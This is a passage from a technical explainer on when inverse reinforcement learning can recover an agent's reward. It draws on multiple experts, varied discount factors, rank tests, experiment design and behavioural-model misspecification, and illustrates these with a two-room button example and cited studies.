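Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose two soft-optimal agents have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if the equation

Φ(s) − γ₁E₁[Φ(s')] = Ψ(s) − γ₂E₂[Ψ(s')]

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the two potentials is constant. With n states and k actions, this is a system of nk equations in 2n unknowns, so the condition usually holds if the actions have varied enough effects on where the agent goes.

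Changing only the discount factor can be enough. If a less patient agent with γ = 0.5 uses the original building, its log-odds of pressing b are 0.5(1 − c) + 0.9c = 0.5 + 0.4c. These depend on c, but less strongly than in the rewired building. The table compares several second environments when R1 is true and the observer knows the original log-odds exactly.

| Second environment | Share of b presses under R1 | Share of b presses under R2 | Presses needed for a standard error of 0.05 in c |
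|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons swapped, γ = 0.9 | 28.9% | 71.1% | 600 |
| Original buttons, γ = 0.5 | 62.2% | 71.1% | 10,600 |
| Original buttons, γ = 0.8 | 69.0% | 71.1% | 187,000 |
| Original buttons, γ = 0.9 | 71.1% | 71.1% | No number is enough |

The first three environments all identify c in principle, but the third is of little use in practice. Cao and colleagues warn that the stability of the recovered reward depends on how well conditioned the system of equations is.

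In one-dimensional linear-quadratic problems, they prove that any two different discount factors suffice to identify a quadratic reward. In Qu and colleagues' third class, where γ = 0.9, the potential Φ(s) = ps added 0.1ps − 0.9pa to the reward. At γ = 0.5, a potential qs adds 0.5qs − 0.5qa. A change to the reward that fits both environments would have to equal both expressions, which is possible only if p and q are both zero.

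Cao and colleagues also ran a numerical test with 10 states, 5 actions and a randomly generated reward. They gave the learning method the exact policy and transition probabilities, so there was no sampling error. With only the policy for γ = 0.95, training from six random starting points drove the loss close to zero but did not recover the true reward. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, training from the same six starting points recovered the true reward up to a constant every time. Cao and colleagues attribute the remaining errors, which were about a tenth as large as before, to the optimiser.

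### A rank test for several experts

Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check directly. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues turn it into a rank test. For each action a, they place the matrix I − γ₁P_a for the first expert beside the corresponding matrix for the second, then stack the results for all actions. The two experts' policies identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. In the two-room example the rank is 3, as required. Each further expert raises the required rank by n.

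If the experts differ only in their discount factors, the test depends only on the differences between the actions' transition matrices. It is then the same as the test for whether one expert identifies a state-only reward.

Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and found the required rank of 35 in all 100 trials. They also used a grid of 100 squares in which a random step sometimes replaced the agent's chosen move. They could identify the reward up to a constant from two experts for whom this happened with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. They could also do so from two experts in the same grid with different discount factors.

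The test needs a safety margin when the analyst has to estimate the transition probabilities. Let ε be the largest error in any transition matrix. The true matrix is certain to pass if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated one exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. In the two-room example that singular value is 0.2, so the conclusion holds if ε is below about 0.11.

### Preferences that no number of experts reveals

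In the building whose lift takes the agent to the other floor after every step, demonstrations never revealed which floor the agent prefers. The floor is an exogenous variable, meaning it changes independently of the agent's actions and everything else in the environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes such a variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward up to a constant, even if the variable behaves differently in each expert's environment. To learn whether the agent likes being upstairs, the observer would need a building where the agent can stop the lift.

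A reward that is not fully identified can still predict the optimal policy in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits two experts gives the right policy in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent, with 400 combinations of square and wind direction. Each expert faced a different distribution of winds. Adding experts narrowed the set of possible rewards up to the fourth expert, but not beyond. The reward was still not fully identified, but it produced the optimal policy under a wind distribution that none of the experts had faced.

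A second test used a standard model of a firm that invests in capital while its productivity changes at random. The model had 400 states, from 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity. Two experts faced productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The matrix had rank 552, below the required 799. One expert alone leaves 400 dimensions of the reward undetermined, and adding the second reduced this to 248. Rewards that depend only on productivity account for 20 of the 248, including the constant. Others remain because investment changes capital in the same way in both environments, so a potential that depends only on capital produces the same shaping term in both. These undetermined dimensions would not have mattered for forecasting the firm's behaviour in a third environment with a shock standard deviation of 0.6, which passed the transfer test.

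The reward became fully identifiable when Rolland and colleagues restricted it to a weighted sum of three features: the firm's output, its capital after depreciation, and its investment. With d features, the matrix gains d columns and the required rank rises to 2n + d − 1. If no combination of the features is constant, the rank can reach 2n + d, and then even the constant is identified. Here the rank reached the maximum, 803, and the method recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1. This result depends largely on the choice of features, which excludes any reward for productivity itself. If the firm's true reward included something other than these features, the restriction would introduce class error.

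### Choosing which environments to observe

An experimenter who can design environments can look for those that reveal the most about the reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose them when the agent is exactly optimal and its reward depends only on the state. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, which no experiment can resolve, covers the reward's scale, any constant added to it, and the all-zero reward, which fits any behaviour. Experimental ambiguity is the rest, which the right environments can eliminate.

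Their first method assumes that the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities. It begins with a tournament in which the experimenter pairs the states and lets the agent stay where it is or move to the other state in its pair. The agent's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar tournament finds the worst.

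The experimenter then gives the agent a new choice in each remaining state. It can stay there for good, or accept a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If it stays, the state is worth at least as much as the gamble. Adjusting α after each choice halves the range of possible rewards for that state, and the experimenter can do this for all the states at once. For 100 states and an accuracy of 1 per cent of the range between worst and best, the whole procedure takes about 21 environments.

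A soft-optimal agent can reveal as much in only two, because its choice frequencies also measure the strength of its preferences.

Most experimenters have less control over the environment, so Amin and Singh's second method chooses from a fixed list. At each step it picks the environment that guarantees the largest cut in the volume of rewards still compatible with the agent's behaviour, whatever the agent does there. They prove that this greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy.

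They tested an approximate version on mazes of 100 squares, where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had 1, and the rest had none. They measured error as the largest mistake about any square's reward, averaged over 20 simulations. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5 even for the best of the many mazes and settings they tried. After 25 mazes, it was 0.27 for the greedy method and 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The random methods seemed to stop improving, possibly because typical random mazes provided no new information. To choose among the remaining reward functions, all the methods used a rule that favours sparse rewards, which suited a test in which 94 squares had no reward.

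In a game, a player can create new environments for an opponent by changing its own strategy. Suppose a poacher chooses between a northern and a southern site. Let v be the extra value of the northern site and f the penalty for meeting a patrol. If rangers patrol the north on 70 per cent of days and the south on 30 per cent, the log-odds that the poacher goes north are v − 0.4f. A preference for the south could therefore come from better hunting there or from fear of the patrols. If the rangers reverse the percentages, the log-odds become v + 0.4f, and the two results determine v and f.

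Bergerault and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for games between a leader and a follower. Their work includes a game where no amount of data from one fixed leader strategy is enough to identify the follower's reward weights. After an initial exploration phase, the leader repeatedly picks the strategy that should provide the most information about those weights, given the current estimate. It then uses the final estimate to plan its play. The leader's expected loss from errors in that estimate falls roughly as √(d/K), where d is the number of weights and K is the number of interactions, and no algorithm can achieve a faster rate in general. In simulated patrols against poachers, the method roughly matched or beat every alternative they tried, including random changes of strategy.

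The algorithm doesn't have to identify every weight. If two rewards lead the follower to respond identically to every strategy available to the leader, the leader loses nothing by confusing them. Trying a new strategy helps when it changes how the follower's options compare in a way that earlier strategies did not, and that comparison affects the leader's decision.

### When ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues generalize this idea. A data source groups together the rewards that would produce the same data, and an application, such as computing a policy, groups together those that would produce the same result. The application tolerates the data source's ambiguity if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result.

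Presses in the original two-room building are therefore enough to compute a policy there, but not to predict what the agent will do after the swap. Someone who needs only that policy can skip the second environment.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that two data sources leave less ambiguity together than either does alone if each can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot. The two buildings meet this condition. R1 and R2 look the same in the original building but not in the rewired one. R1 and a reward of −0.9 for pressing b look the same in the rewired building, where both give log-odds of −0.9, but not in the original.

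Collecting a different kind of data in the original building can also help. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that compares short fragments of behaviour and makes soft-optimal errors. Unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward for every possible move. In the two-room building, the observer could ask the agent to choose between pressing a once in room B and pressing a once in room A. An agent with R1 would choose room B about 73 per cent of the time, while one with R2 would be indifferent.

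The benefit of a second environment also depends on the reward class. If a reward may depend on the next room as well as on the room and button, the two buildings have no rewards in common. After the swap, the only reward for b that matters is the one for arriving in A, which the original building did not constrain. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on the next state, a reward learned in one environment can be almost arbitrary wherever the transitions have changed. The room-and-button class avoids this problem by assuming that the reward for a press does not depend on where it leads.

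Allowing rewards to depend on the next room also creates an ambiguity that no rewiring can resolve. An agent that receives 1 for each step in B behaves the same as one that receives 0.9 for each arrival in B, whichever button leads there. These two rewards differ by shaping on the actual next state, which leaves behaviour unchanged under all transition probabilities. The ambiguity does not affect predictions of behaviour in any rewired building as long as the discount factor γ stays at 0.9. At γ = 0.5, the log-odds of choosing B would be 0.5 for the first agent and 0.9 for the second, so the two rewards would predict different behaviour and observing the agent could distinguish them.

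### Errors in the behavioural model

All these gains depend on correctly modelling how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Suppose the agent has reward R1 but nobody tells it about the swap, and it keeps pressing b 71.1 per cent of the time out of habit. An observer who assumes that it knows the new wiring will solve 0.9(2c − 1) = 0.9 and conclude that c = 1. After 10,000 presses the standard error will be about 0.012, but the estimate will have the largest error possible for a c between 0 and 1. The test described earlier will not detect the mistake, because the log-odds have changed by the same amount, zero, in both rooms.

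A wrong discount factor causes a similar error. Suppose the observer believes that the second agent has γ = 0.5, but its true value is 0.6. If R1 is the true reward, the agent's log-odds in the original building are 0.6, and the observer solves 0.5 + 0.4c = 0.6 to get c = 0.25. In the weaker comparison, a smaller mistake in γ produces a larger error. If the observer assumes γ = 0.8 and the true value is 0.85, the estimate is c = 0.5. With 187,000 presses, this estimate would be precise but still wrong.

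*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines how much error the standard behavioural models tolerate when the observer learns from one environment. It calls a model robust to an error if the learned reward still ranks all policies correctly. The soft-optimal model is robust to a wrong temperature, which only rescales the reward, and to no other error. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities, even the optimal policy under the learned reward may be wrong. This standard is strict, since a model fails if a single policy moves in the ranking. Skalse and Abate expect small errors to do less harm but do not work out how much.

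Using two experts requires assuming that both have the same reward. It may be hard to find two people who want the same things but differ in patience by a known amount. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert whose environment changes over time. This makes it more plausible that the reward stays the same, but the expert needs time to adapt after each change. In the two-room building, the observer could check whether the share of b presses drifts after the swap and leave out the presses made before the share settles.
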